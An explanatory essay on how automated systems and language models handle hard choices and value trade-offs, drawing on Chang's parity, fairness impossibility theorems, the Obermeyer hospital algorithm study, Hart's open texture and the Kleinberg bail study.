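Suppose the office scores its two options out of 10 on relief for the debtor and on fairness to other debtors. The full waiver gets 8 for relief and 4 for fairness, and the half waiver gets 5 and 7.5. If *w* is the weight on relief and 1 − *w* the weight on fairness, the totals are:

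- full waiver: 8*w* + 4(1 − *w*) = 4 + 4*w*
- half waiver: 5*w* + 7.5(1 − *w*) = 7.5 − 2.5*w*

With equal weights, the full waiver scores 6 and the half waiver 6.25, so the program recommends the half waiver. The totals are equal only when *w* is 3.5/6.5, or about 0.54. Even then the options aren't on a par, because the slightest improvement to the full waiver would put it ahead. Whatever the weights, one total is higher or the two are equal, so the totals can't represent parity. More complicated formulas have the same problem if they give each option a single number.

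A designer might try to fix this by treating any two options whose totals differ by less than 0.3 as a hard choice, but this rule would also misclassify some easy choices. With equal weights, it would correctly classify the choice between the full and half waivers as hard. But suppose that publishing reasons raises the full waiver's scores to 8.2 and 4.2. The improved version beats the original on both criteria, so the choice between them is easy, yet the program would classify it as hard because their totals differ by only 0.2.

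The other method avoids weights. It finds the Pareto front, which is the set of options that no other option beats. One option beats another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. The full waiver scores higher on relief and the half waiver on fairness, so both are on the front. This shows that choosing between them involves a trade-off, but not whether the choice is hard, because the front can also contain options that are easy to choose between. Suppose the office found a repayment plan that scored 7.9 for relief and 9 for fairness. The full waiver would stay on the front because it is still ahead on relief by 0.1, but the choice would be easy because the plan is far better on fairness.

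The Pareto front also requires a score on every criterion. The taster in Chang's example had only one criterion, tastiness, and couldn't rank the pie and the sorbet on it. Chang accordingly rejects a relaxed version of the rule behind the front, arguing that if a legal career and a philosophical one are on a par in every respect except salary, the better-paid one isn't necessarily better overall.

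### An ensemble of weightings

Wang recommends a different design, an ensemble, as the most promising way for a machine to identify hard choices. The machine compares the options under many weightings that the designers consider permissible. If the same option comes out ahead under every weighting, it is the better one, and if the result depends on the weighting, the machine flags the case as hard.

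In the waiver example, suppose the office allows any weight on relief from 0.4 to 0.6. These are the totals at three points in the range:

| Weight on relief | Full waiver | Half waiver | Full waiver with published reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.6 | 6.5 | 5.8 |
| 0.5 | 6.0 | 6.25 | 6.2 |
| 0.6 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 6.6 |

The half waiver scores higher at a weight of 0.4 and the full waiver scores higher at 0.6, with the switch at about 0.54, so the program flags the case. Publishing reasons moves the switch to about 0.51, which is still inside the range, so the program flags the improved case too. A single weighted sum couldn't produce this behaviour. The ensemble also gets the easy comparison right, ranking the full waiver with published reasons 0.2 above the one without at every weight.

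A big enough improvement does settle the matter. If the full waiver gained more than 0.9 on both criteria, it would win even at 0.4, and the flag would disappear. Checking this also takes little computation. With two criteria, the gap between the totals changes at a constant rate as the weight changes, so a program only has to check the two ends of the range.

The ensemble can flag cases that Chang wouldn't count as hard. Suppose the office could also grant an almost full waiver that scored 7.9 for relief and 4.1 for fairness. Its ranking against the full waiver would reverse at a weight of 0.5, so the program would flag a choice between two nearly identical options. The program could filter out such cases by running the small-improvement test. If it adds 0.2 to both of the full waiver's scores, the full waiver beats the almost full one at every weight but still doesn't beat the half waiver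 at every weight.

The more serious difficulty is that someone has to choose the range. If the office allowed only weights from 0.4 to 0.5, the half waiver would always win, and if it allowed only weights from 0.55 to 0.6, the full waiver would, so nobody would see a hard choice in either case. No calculation can determine which range is right, so whoever sets it is deciding how much weight the office may give the debtor's interests compared with everyone else's. That decision looks much more like the rule question than the waiver question. The range also affects how many cases officials must review, so a manager who is short of staff could cut the queue by quietly narrowing the range.

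A flag doesn't show why the weightings gave different results. Several may be equally defensible, or there may be one right weighting that the designers don't know. In the second case, the office should find out more before choosing.

### Learning the weights from people's choices

Designers could try to avoid choosing weights by learning them from people. They repeatedly show someone two options and ask which she prefers, then fit a model that reproduces the answers as closely as possible. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) describes how researchers use this method for decisions such as whom a runaway trolley should spare, but questions it because one person can hold several conflicting values that can't be reduced to one another.

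The problem appears in the commonly used Bradley–Terry model, which assigns each option a strength and makes the chance that a person picks one option over another depend only on the difference between their strengths. If her answers split evenly between the full and the half waiver, the model assigns both the same strength. It must then predict that she will choose the full waiver with published reasons equally often over the half waiver and over the plain full waiver. But she would presumably choose the version with published reasons over the plain one nearly every time while still splitting almost evenly between it and the half waiver, and no assignment of strengths can match both patterns.

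A single answer is even less informative. In Goodman's example, Alice picks apple pie over lemon sorbet. On the standard model, she must think the pie is at least as good as the sorbet, so she should prefer pie with cream to sorbet. If the two desserts are on a par, neither conclusion follows. The designers could reduce the problem by letting her answer that neither dessert is better and that the two aren't equal, but they would then need a model that can represent that answer.

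Wang concludes that preference-based methods for aligning AI systems with human values are unreliable for hard choices. This affects large language models, because developers commonly train them on people's choices between pairs of answers. A language model can write that a choice is hard because it learned from text in which people say so, even if the training that shaped its answers never distinguished parity from a tie.

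*Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* gives another reason for caution about language models. Truths about the world have to be consistent with each other, so a model trained on incomplete data can fill some gaps by working out what would fit. Two values can conflict without either being mistaken, so this strategy works less well for practical questions. The paper concludes that people therefore have to do more of the deliberating themselves.

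### What a machine should do with a hard choice

Goodman draws the strictest conclusion, arguing that AI can't resolve any choice that can't be expressed in one number and that people shouldn't ask it to. His reason is that machine learning needs an objective function, which turns all the good and bad features of a result into one number for the system to raise or lower. His main example is an algorithm that recommends job candidates and is supposed to be fair to men and women. Researchers have proposed more than twenty definitions of fairness, and Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved that three attractive conditions generally can't all hold at once. Goodman infers that some of the definitions are on a par and that only people can commit to one.

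Kleinberg's proof doesn't establish parity, because two goals can be incompatible even when one is clearly more important. As Goodman accepts, a machine can apply a definition once people have committed to it. His limit on automation therefore applies to choosing the objective, and many of the later decisions could still be automated.

Others think that machines could at least recognise a hard choice. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2022) argue that an algorithm can compare very different things if it has a "covering value", the respect in which it should compare them, and if parity is one of its possible outputs. Wang's ensemble also gives less reason for pessimism than Goodman's position, because although each weighting still produces a single number, the disagreement among the weightings provides information that one number lacks.

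Chang wants to redesign AI systems around a "parity model", which she described in The Dartmouth's *Oxford professor Ruth Chang discusses AI and human values* (2024). In this model, a system has a fourth possible output besides better, worse and equal, and it passes the decision to a human when it reaches that output. This differs from the more familiar idea that a program should hand over cases it is likely to get wrong, because in a hard choice neither answer is an error.

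Ruth Chang thinks machines can't make commitments for people, which is a reason to involve a person even when neither answer is an error. In Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview in an Oxford student newspaper, she responds to the objection that a machine that ignored parity would still decide the easy cases well. She gives the example of parents who choose their child's career, city and spouse. Each choice may be perfectly reasonable, but the child ends up as the person the parents wanted. Chang thinks the same would happen if people let machines settle their hard choices.

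Her example is strongest for choices about one's own life. The woman in the benefits office doesn't make the waiver decision, because an official or a program makes it for her. To apply here, the argument would have to be that the public, through its officials, should decide what kind of benefits system it has. That is a good reason for people to choose the range of weights, but a weaker reason for an official to decide every case within it.

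Wang thinks machines can't resolve hard choices because no known technique lets them deliberate and change their own goals. It is easy to write a program that crudely imitates resolving one. At its first hard waiver, the program could draw a weight at random from the permissible range, say 0.57, grant the full waiver and use 0.57 in every later case. To an outsider, the office would seem to have committed itself to that weight, and it would treat similar debtors alike. On Chang's view, this would still be only a coin toss, because nobody had committed to the number. Whoever installed the program would still be responsible for letting it choose the weight.

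AI may still be able to help with these choices. Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, argues that AI can assist people while they commit to an option, but can't make the options' values determine a choice that they don't determine without it. Chang's research project at Oxford is working on this kind of help. *The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes an app that would take a person through the values at stake in a choice and ask what she might commit to. In the project's recruitment example, a system flags candidates who are on a par, and the hiring committee decides which values matter most. The committee's answer then changes how the algorithm treats later applicants, so the committee would also be setting hiring policy when it chose a candidate.

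The one-year project used simplified "toy" models, and neither the faculty's description nor Cherwell's February 2026 interview reports test results. The faculty also mentions an early-stage project, led by Goodman, to help military commanders recognise hard choices. In a 2021 paper, Goodman ruled out handing such choices to AI but did not rule out using AI to point them out.

Wang argues, against Chang, that fast systems can't hand every hard choice back to people. A self-driving car with half a second to choose between two ways of swerving can't wait for a person. Slower systems might ask too often, because even trivial choices can be hard, and nobody wants a household robot to ask which of two good toasters to buy. Tech Policy Press' *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?* argues that whether to delegate a decision should depend on the structure of the choice and the values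 involved, not on the stakes. That seems right about what makes a choice hard, but an office with limited staff also has to consider how much each case matters. Some people may also prefer not to make the worst choices themselves, and the philosopher John Danaher sees an advantage in letting machines make some tragic ones.

People can only make the car's choice beforehand, by deciding what it will do when its permissible weightings favour different options. The benefits office has more time, so it could stop collecting the woman's debt while an official reads her file. An official who also finds the options on a par still has to pick one and sign the letter.

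## How an automated system turns an open question into a calculation

Suppose the benefits office commissions a program to pick out debtors who should get a hardship waiver. Before the program can score anyone's file, a team has to state its purpose, choose something measurable for it to predict, choose data and categories, fit or write its rules, set a threshold and decide what happens if nobody steps in. Few of these choices have a single right answer when the team starts work. Once the team has made them, the program only has to calculate. An official who sees a score of 0.43 may have no way of finding out what the team chose.

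### The purpose and the proxy

Before a programmer can automate the rule "waive a debt when recovery would be too harsh", someone must specify its purpose. The office might want to keep debtors from losing their homes or to stop chasing money it will never collect, and the choice affects whose debts are waived. Managers usually settle this in a contract or project brief, so anyone who obtains the document can at least read what they chose.

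The team then has to represent the purpose with a quantity in the office's records. The database has no column for hardship, but it has one for missed repayments, so the team might train the program to predict who will default on a repayment plan. A woman who keeps up her payments by skipping meals would count as someone without hardship.

American hospitals have used an algorithm with a similar flaw. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a commercial product that helped health systems choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Their records covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large academic hospital. The extra care was meant for the patients who would benefit most. The health systems assumed that these were the patients with the greatest needs, and the manufacturer used the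 next year's medical costs as a proxy for need.

The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995, so checking the predictions against costs would have revealed little wrong. But at the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients 3.8. The health system spent about $1,801 a year less on a Black patient than on a White patient with the same number of chronic illnesses. The researchers suggest several reasons, including barriers to getting care and lower trust in doctors. The algorithm didn't use race as an input, but the spending difference was already in the costs it was predicting.

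To measure the effect, the researchers simulated swapping healthier White patients just above the cut-off for sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. This raised the Black share of patients the algorithm automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also trained three new predictors that differed only in their target. When the target was total cost, 14.1% of the highest-risk group were Black. The figure was 21.0% for avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) and 26.7% for the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. Each predictor did reasonably well on the other two targets, so a team that looked only at accuracy would have had little reason to prefer one.

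The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data for about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. It then worked with the researchers on a target that combined health with cost, which reduced the measured bias by 84%. Cost had been an understandable target, since one aim of the extra care was to save money and much of the industry also predicted cost. The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy, because a doctor has to diagnose a condition before it enters the records. People who rarely see a doctor therefore look healthier than they are. None of the three targets measures how much a patient would gain from the extra care.

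Outsiders usually can't check a choice like this, because companies rarely disclose what their algorithms predict. Obermeyer and colleagues could check it because they had the algorithm's inputs, outputs and target.

Data scientists sometimes choose a target because it is easier to predict or because others have used it. For *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed fifteen data scientists, eight in education and seven in health care. One had planned to predict complications of diabetes, measured by heart problems, but found these hard to predict and switched to kidney function. This data scientist was only demonstrating a method and would have been stricter in a clinic, but the switch changed what "complications" meant. Another, working on university admissions, suggested predicting whether a student's grade average would exceed 3.0 because other teams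 had used that target.

The interviewees were much stricter about accuracy than about whether a target measured the right thing, probably because accuracy, unlike validity, fits into one number. One dropped any project that scored below 0.7 on a standard accuracy measure, on which guessing scores 0.5. Fifteen interviews can't establish how common these habits are, but an earlier study of a corporate data-science team found something similar. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) concludes that business requirements and available data shaped how the team defined its problems far more than its members' moral beliefs did.

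### Data and categories

A team can choose a sensible target and still train its model on data from the wrong people. Another data scientist interviewed by Guerdan and colleagues built a model to flag patients at risk of coeliac disease, and it predicted test results well. The data scientist then noticed that doctors had ordered the test only for patients who already looked ill, whereas the model was meant for everyone who came to the clinic, and the project ended there. A hardship program trained on past waivers would have the same weakness, because the office only has decisions about debtors who asked for a waiver.

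Someone also has to define the categories. One interviewee spent 20 to 30 rounds with a vet working out which entries in a dog's records should count as diabetes, and accepted that about 10% of diseases would get the wrong label. In a benefits office, someone has to decide what counts as a household and choose the period over which to measure income. Australia's Robodebt scheme, for example, averaged annual income across fortnights in which people had earned very different amounts.

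Often the person who made the choice left long ago and had a different use in mind, like whoever designed the billing records used to train the hospital algorithm. *Is there an Ethical Operational Research?* (Bellenguez, Brauner and Tsoukiàs, 2022) gives the example of an analyst who must decide which territory to count before calculating the economic impact of new infrastructure. The client may formally agree to the boundary without realising how much the result depends on it.

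### Fitting the rules or writing them

If the program learns from data, an optimisation procedure sets the weights, but people still choose the kind of formula. Bellenguez and colleagues point out that adding up scores on different criteria assumes that a gain on one can make up for a loss on another. The weighted sums that Wang criticises rely on the same assumption. Bellenguez and colleagues think the analyst should drop the method if the client rejects this assumption, but the client can only do so if somebody tells them about it.

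If the rules come from a statute, a programmer has to translate them into code, a practice known as "rules as code". The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained much of the difficulty in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), using the example of a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart calls the clear cases the core of the word's meaning and the doubtful ones its penumbra. In the penumbra, the wording doesn't settle the answer, so someone has to take responsibility for giving one.

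Hart also describes a bad way to do it. A judge thinks of an ordinary car, notices that it normally travels on land, can carry a person and can move under its own power, and treats these three features as the meaning of "vehicle" in every case. Bicycles may then enter the park and electric toy cars may not. Hart doubted that real judges were ever quite so mechanical, but a programmer who writes a conventional program needs a test that comes out true or false, such as:

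```
vehicle = used_on_land and carries_person and self_propelled
```

This line would also ban motorised wheelchairs, which the council presumably never meant to do.

More careful wording would solve only part of the problem. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart argues that legislators can't foresee every combination of facts, so they haven't decided what they want in the cases they didn't foresee. A council that bans cars for the sake of quiet hasn't yet considered how much quiet it would give up for children in electric toy cars. If it fixes the definition of "car" now, it settles that question too, but "in the dark". Hart calls this feature of rules their open texture.

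He still thought some rules should be precise. People need many rules they can apply to themselves without asking an official, and a fixed rule works well when one feature of a case nearly always outweighs the rest. A law against killing can be fixed because it needs only a few exceptions, but a duty to take reasonable care can't be, because the sensible precautions vary too much from case to case.

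Lon Fuller, a critic of Hart's, thought even the core was less secure than this. *Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) discusses Fuller's example of a truck in perfect working order that people want to set up in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, but Fuller argued that nobody can tell whether the rule applies to it without asking what the rule is for.

Fuller's objection is a particular problem for automation. An office can program a system to send doubtful cases to an official, but the truck passes all three tests, so the system would class it as a vehicle without sending it to an official.

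Supporters of computational law mostly accept that some provisions should stay out of code. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observes that lawmakers intend words like "reasonable" and "good faith" to be hard to formalise. It treats tax law as suitable for code and constitutional interpretation as unsuitable. But tax law has vague words too, just as benefits law contains both the $250 limit for small debts and "special circumstances". The choice of what to code therefore has to be made for each provision, and sometimes for separate parts of one. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), Australian commentators think code suits prescriptive rules, but they would leave a provision to a person if applying it takes judgement.

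When an office does code a provision, people can easily mistake the programmer's reading of it for the law itself. *From Legal Contracts to Legal Calculi* (2022) warns that code is always more specific than the legal text, so developers can build in their own interpretation. A court normally hears a dispute over meaning after someone has acted, whereas the code enforces one meaning beforehand. Publishing the code helps only people who can read it. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes another remedy for its own coded clauses: keep the ordinary legal text alongside the code and interpret that text in the usual way, so that a lawyer can compare the two.

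### The threshold

Suppose the program now gives each debtor a probability *p* that recovery would cause serious hardship. The office still has to decide how high *p* must be before it waives the debt. Let C<sub>1</sub> be the cost of waiving wrongly, when there would have been no serious hardship, and C<sub>2</sub> the cost of failing to waive when there would. If a right decision costs nothing, the expected costs are:

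- waive: (1 − *p*) × C<sub>1</sub>
- don't waive: *p* × C<sub>2</sub>

Waiving has the lower expected cost when (1 − *p*)C<sub>1</sub> is less than *p*C<sub>2</sub>. Adding *p*C<sub>1</sub> to both sides gives C<sub>1</sub> < *p*(C<sub>1</sub> + C<sub>2</sub>), so the office should waive when

*p* > C<sub>1</sub> / (C<sub>1</sub> + C<sub>2</sub>).

If one office gives a wrong waiver a weight of 1 and a wrong refusal a weight of 4, its threshold is 1/5, or 0.2. If a second office reverses those weights, its threshold is 0.8. A debtor with a probability of 0.5 gets a waiver from the first office but not the second, although both run the same program and agree about her prospects. They disagree about how bad it is to lose public money compared with driving someone into hardship, and data about debtors cannot settle that disagreement.

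The formula also works backwards. An office that sets its threshold at 0.8 is acting as if a wrong waiver were four times as bad as a wrong refusal, even if the manager picked 0.8 because it sounded strict. An outsider who knows the threshold can therefore work out the value judgement and ask the office to defend it. This inference assumes that the probabilities are accurate and that the harm from each kind of error is the same for every debtor. The harm usually varies, since being wrongly refused a $30,000 waiver is worse than being wrongly refused a $300 one.

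Estimates of these costs vary widely in criminal justice. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites figures for tools that predict reoffending, in which missing a future offender costs between 2.6 and more than 15 times as much as wrongly classing someone as high-risk. The formula gives a threshold of about 0.28 for a ratio of 2.6 and 0.06 for a ratio of 15. A defendant with a 10% chance of reoffending would be low-risk at the first threshold and high-risk at the second. At the second threshold, about 15 out of 16 people right at the cut-off would not reoffend.

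Sometimes nobody estimates the costs because the budget sets the threshold. The hospital algorithm automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile, so 3% would qualify no matter how sick the population was. If the population got sicker, a patient could fall below the threshold without getting any healthier.

### What happens by default

In the hospital, patients above the 97th percentile were automatically put forward for extra care. For other patients above the 55th, the algorithm referred the case to the patient's own doctor, with some background information and a request to consider enrolment. Doctors got no such prompt for patients below the 55th. Extra care was therefore the default only for the few patients at the top, and everyone else went without it unless a doctor acted. Doctors corrected only a little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared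 with 18.3% under random selection among patients with similar scores and 26.9% if the patients with the worst predicted health at each score had been chosen.

The benefits office has to choose a default too. If officials take six months to read a flagged file, the woman might go on repaying in the meantime or the office might pause collection, and for someone close to eviction this could matter more than the decision itself. The program also has to handle a debtor who never answers the letter asking about her rent. A programmer who fills the blank field with zero has decided that she has no rent to pay, probably without thinking of it as a decision about hardship.

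Defaults are hard to notice afterwards because they often leave no record of a decision. A debtor whom the office refuses gets a letter and can appeal, while one whom the program never flagged just keeps getting bills.

### A conflict that arithmetic can't settle

Suppose the office also uses a program to choose which claimants to investigate for overpayment, and people complain that it treats two groups differently. The office could check whether the program's flags are right equally often in both groups (precision), whether it misses the same share of overpaid claimants in each group (the miss rate), and whether it wrongly flags the same share of correctly paid claimants in each group (the false-positive rate). All three checks seem reasonable, but an imperfect program generally can't pass them all unless the groups have the same rate of overpayment.

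Take 1,000 claimants from each group. The office has overpaid 10% of those in group A and 30% of those in group B. The program has a precision of 0.6 and a miss rate of 0.4 for both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Overpaid | 100 | 300 |
| Paid correctly | 900 | 700 |
| Overpaid and flagged | 60 | 180 |
| Paid correctly but flagged | 40 | 120 |
| False-positive rate | 40/900 = 4.4% | 120/700 = 17.1% |

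A claimant in group B who has done nothing wrong is almost four times as likely to face an investigation as one in group A. Chouldechova gives the general formula, in which *p* is now the share of the group that was overpaid (the base rate), PPV the precision, FNR the miss rate and FPR the false-positive rate:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The last two factors multiply to 0.4 for both groups here, so only the first can differ, and it is 1/9 for group A and 3/7 for group B. The office could lower group B's false-positive rate to 4.4% and keep precision at 0.6, but the program would then miss about 84% of the overpaid claimants in that group instead of 40%. The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal or if the program never flags anyone wrongly.

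In the dispute over COMPAS, an American tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, both sides had the numbers right but used different definitions of fairness. The news organisation ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to get a high-risk score. The company behind COMPAS replied that a high-risk score was right about equally often for both groups. In the data from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black and 39% of White defendants reoffended. If high-risk scores were right equally often for both groups and the tool missed the same share of reoffenders in each, that difference alone would make the false-positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants.

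The theorem shows that the office can't satisfy every measure at once, but not which one it should give up. If a flag leads to a frightening letter and months without benefit, there is a good case for giving most weight to the people the program wrongly flags. If it leads to a phone call, precision may matter more. There is also reason to question the base rates, because some of the difference between them may come from the choice of proxy. Obermeyer and colleagues note that measured crime, for example, partly reflects which groups the police watch most closely.

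An algorithm could also choose between conflicting ethical criteria, as Perrier (2021) suggests in *Computability, Complexity, Consistency and Controllability*, if someone gave it a rule such as "prefer equal false-positive rates whenever a flag stops a payment". But the person who wrote that rule would have made the choice, further removed from the case. Perrier's argument about checking is stronger, since nobody can audit millions of automated decisions by hand. Bellenguez and colleagues want analysts to explain to clients what an impossibility theorem means for their problem and what they would give up with each partial solution. That would at least present the choice to someone with the authority to make it.

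### Instructions and training in place of weights

A large language model removes some of these difficulties. The office could give it the woman's file and the instruction "recommend a waiver if recovery would be too harsh, but be fair to people who have repaid". Nobody has to define "harsh" in code. A model would probably treat a motorised wheelchair as outside what the council had in mind, and it might even handle the truck.

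The instruction doesn't specify how to weigh harshness against unfairness to others, yet the model still recommends something. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares the model's position with a judge's. Training data works somewhat like precedent, because both the judge and the model extend past patterns to a new case. When several extensions fit equally well, a judge turns to values such as justice or policy, and developers try to train values into a model for the same purpose. Caputo, who wrote most of the essay in 2024, asks whose values these should be and argues that models are already acting like judges, not just assisting them.

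The answer depends partly on how the developer trains the model. One method collects people's preferences between pairs of answers, which leaves the priorities to those people and whoever wrote their guidelines. Another, called constitutional AI, trains the model to follow written principles. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, drew on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights for a set it published in 2023. Outsiders can read such principles and object to them, which they can't do with a million individual preferences. But a list that includes both compassion and fairness has the same gap as the office's instruction.

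Decided cases could fill some of that gap. *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (2024) takes Hart's idea that precedents gradually make a vague rule more definite and applies it to specifying how AI systems should behave. An office could give the model fifty past waivers with reasons. Whoever picked them would be setting much of the office's hardship policy, but that choice would be easier to inspect than a weight inside a model because anyone can read the cases.

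Developers may not need anyone's preferences for the parts of law that have definite answers. *Closing the Loop* (2026) discusses using formally verified law as a training signal, so that a legal model receives a reward when its answer matches what the coded rules imply. The paper separates "bound determinations", which correspond to Hart's core, from open-textured ones. The method would suit the income question well, because a program can check the answer. Writing such a check for the waiver question would be much harder without first deciding what counts as hardship.

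Caputo's comparison with judges is weakest on accountability. A judge gives reasons, and a higher court can overturn her decision. A model can also write out reasons, but they may not describe what produced its recommendation. Developers usually build some randomness into a model's answers, so the same file could get a waiver on one run and not on the next.

The office never set a threshold, but it can still estimate roughly where the model's recommendation changes. It could invent a few hundred case files, vary the rent arrears, illness and savings one at a time, run each file several times and record the results. Managers could then decide whether they agree with the approximate threshold this reveals. They would have to repeat the test each time the developer released a new version, because the threshold could change without anyone in the office deciding to change it.

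## How human and algorithmic decisions compare in accuracy and consistency

The strongest evidence for automating decisions comes from studies of prediction. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty comparisons of how well clinicians and simple statistical formulas predicted outcomes such as college grades and parole violations. In nearly all of them, the formula did at least as well as the clinicians.

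William Grove and colleagues combined 136 studies comparing experts' predictions with those of formulas in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000). On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate. Depending on the analysis, the formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and the experts did substantially better in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate, which is still a reason to use the formula if it costs less. The formulas kept their advantage against experienced experts, and the experts did relatively worse when they had information from an interview.

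Algorithms are not always better than people. *Psychological AI* points out that COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending, uses more than 130 variables but predicts no better than poorly paid online workers with little or no experience. In the best-known version of that test, however, the workers were told after each answer whether they were right. When Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues repeated it in 2020, people did much worse without this feedback, which judges rarely get, and the algorithms beat them.

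### Noise

One reason formulas do well is that they give the same answer to the same file. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, in *Noise* (2021), define noise as unwanted variation in judgements that ought to be identical. They separate it from bias, which is the average error, using a standard formula:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Suppose five officials estimate a debtor's spare income at $90, $100, $110, $120 and $130 a week, and the true figure is $100. Their average is $110, so the bias is 10 and its square is 100. The variance of the estimates around that average, or noise², is 200, so the mean squared error is 300. If the office told all five to use $110, the mean squared error would fall to 100 without anyone learning the true figure.

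Real officials can differ by far more than this. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Jaya Ramji-Nogales and colleagues found that Colombians seeking asylum in Miami's immigration court had a 5% chance of success with one judge and an 88% chance with another. Differences between their cases could hardly explain a gap that large. In a 1974 study, fifty American federal judges proposed sentences from the same files. For one extortionist, the proposals ran from three years in prison and no fine to twenty years and a $65,000 fine.

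Some of the variation is predictable once you know the judge, but for people who can't choose their judge, the outcome still depends partly on luck. *Judicial analytics and the great transformation of American Law* describes a study of 26 appellate judges who later joined the US Supreme Court. The judge with the most Republican pattern of citing precedents was 32 percentage points more likely to cast a conservative vote than the judge with the most Democratic pattern.

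### The bail study

Jon Kleinberg and colleagues made the best-known case for preferring an algorithm to judges in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). They used records of more than 750,000 people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013 whose release before trial was up to a judge. New York law required judges to consider only whether a defendant would fail to appear in court, so the researchers trained an algorithm to predict this from the charges and the defendant's record and age. They tested it on cases not used in training.

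Judges released nearly half of the defendants whom the algorithm ranked as the riskiest 1%, and 56% of those released missed court. In the researchers' simulation, jailing people in order of predicted risk cut crime, which here mostly meant missed court dates, by up to 24.7% with the same number in jail. Alternatively, the city could have jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime. The algorithm could produce gains like these while reducing racial disparities in who went to jail. Even a model the researchers built to imitate the judges' own typical decisions did better than the judges, apparently because what judges saw in the courtroom added more noise than information.

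These figures are hard to establish because a defendant in jail can't miss a court date. If the algorithm would have released someone whom the judge jailed, nobody knows what that person would have done. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes it as having to evaluate a new system with data collected under the system it might replace.

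Kleinberg and colleagues partly got around the problem because some judges are more lenient than others and, as *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) puts it, defendants reach them quasi-randomly. The method works roughly like this, with invented numbers:

1. A lenient and a strict judge each see 100 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 miss court. The strict judge releases 80, of whom 14 miss court.
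2. The strict judge has therefore jailed ten more people and prevented four missed court dates.
3. The algorithm now picks the ten riskiest of the 90 people whom the lenient judge released. The records show what each of them did.
4. If seven of the ten missed court, jailing them would have prevented seven missed dates, with as many people in jail as under the strict judge.

This comparison shows which additional people to jail, but it includes no outcomes for people whom even the lenient judge detained. To estimate how many of them the city could have released, the researchers had to assume they would have behaved much like released defendants with similar records. The researchers still found gains under more pessimistic assumptions. But a judge may have jailed someone because of something that isn't in the records, such as a remark about leaving town.

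*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) analyses this possibility formally. If the judge knows things that the algorithm doesn't, the paper can only derive a range for the algorithm's performance, and only for certain ways of counting errors. To get a single figure, it has to assume that the judge's choice among defendants with the same records is unrelated to how they would behave, and that every kind of defendant has some chance of release. The second assumption can fail too, because some defendants may be ineligible for bail, as *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out.

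Money also affects whose outcomes researchers can see. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that a judge may set bail at an amount the defendant has to pay to be released. Defendants who can't afford it stay in jail, so the data lack their outcomes even if the judge was willing to release them.

Even with these problems, the bail study gives good reason to think that judges often misjudge risk. But the gains are simulated, on the assumption that judges do not override the algorithm's ranking.

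### Language models as judges

Recent studies have tested language models as judges. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, an experiment previously run on American federal judges. In the original, *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*, Spamann and Kloehn (2016) gave 32 judges (Posner and Saran count 31) 55 minutes to decide a war-crimes appeal adapted from a real one. Some judges read about a sympathetic defendant and others about an unsympathetic one. The researchers also varied whether an earlier case supported the defendant's side.

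The defendant's character had a significant effect on the judges, but the precedent did not. Katz, in *Reducing Sympathy Bias*, reports that their rates of upholding the lower court differed by up to 45%. None of them mentioned the defendant's character in their written reasons.

GPT-4o did the opposite, as law students had. Precedent strongly affected its decisions, and the defendant's character didn't. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that another model drafted and Posner and Saran lightly edited, describes their attempts to change this with prompts. They asked GPT-4o to predict how a panel of judges would rule and told it to consider sympathy, but it dismissed sympathy as legally irrelevant.

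In a follow-up, Posner and Saran gave newer models, including GPT-5, a task from Klerman and Spamann's *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (2022). In that experiment, 61 federal judges had 50 minutes to decide a case about a car accident, in which they had to work out which state's law applied. Half the judges sat in an imaginary court in Wyoming, where a fixed rule selected the law of the state where the accident happened. The others sat in an imaginary court in South Dakota, where a looser standard applied. The judges followed the law about 77% of the time under the rule but less than half the time under the standard. This time, sympathy had no detectable effect on them.

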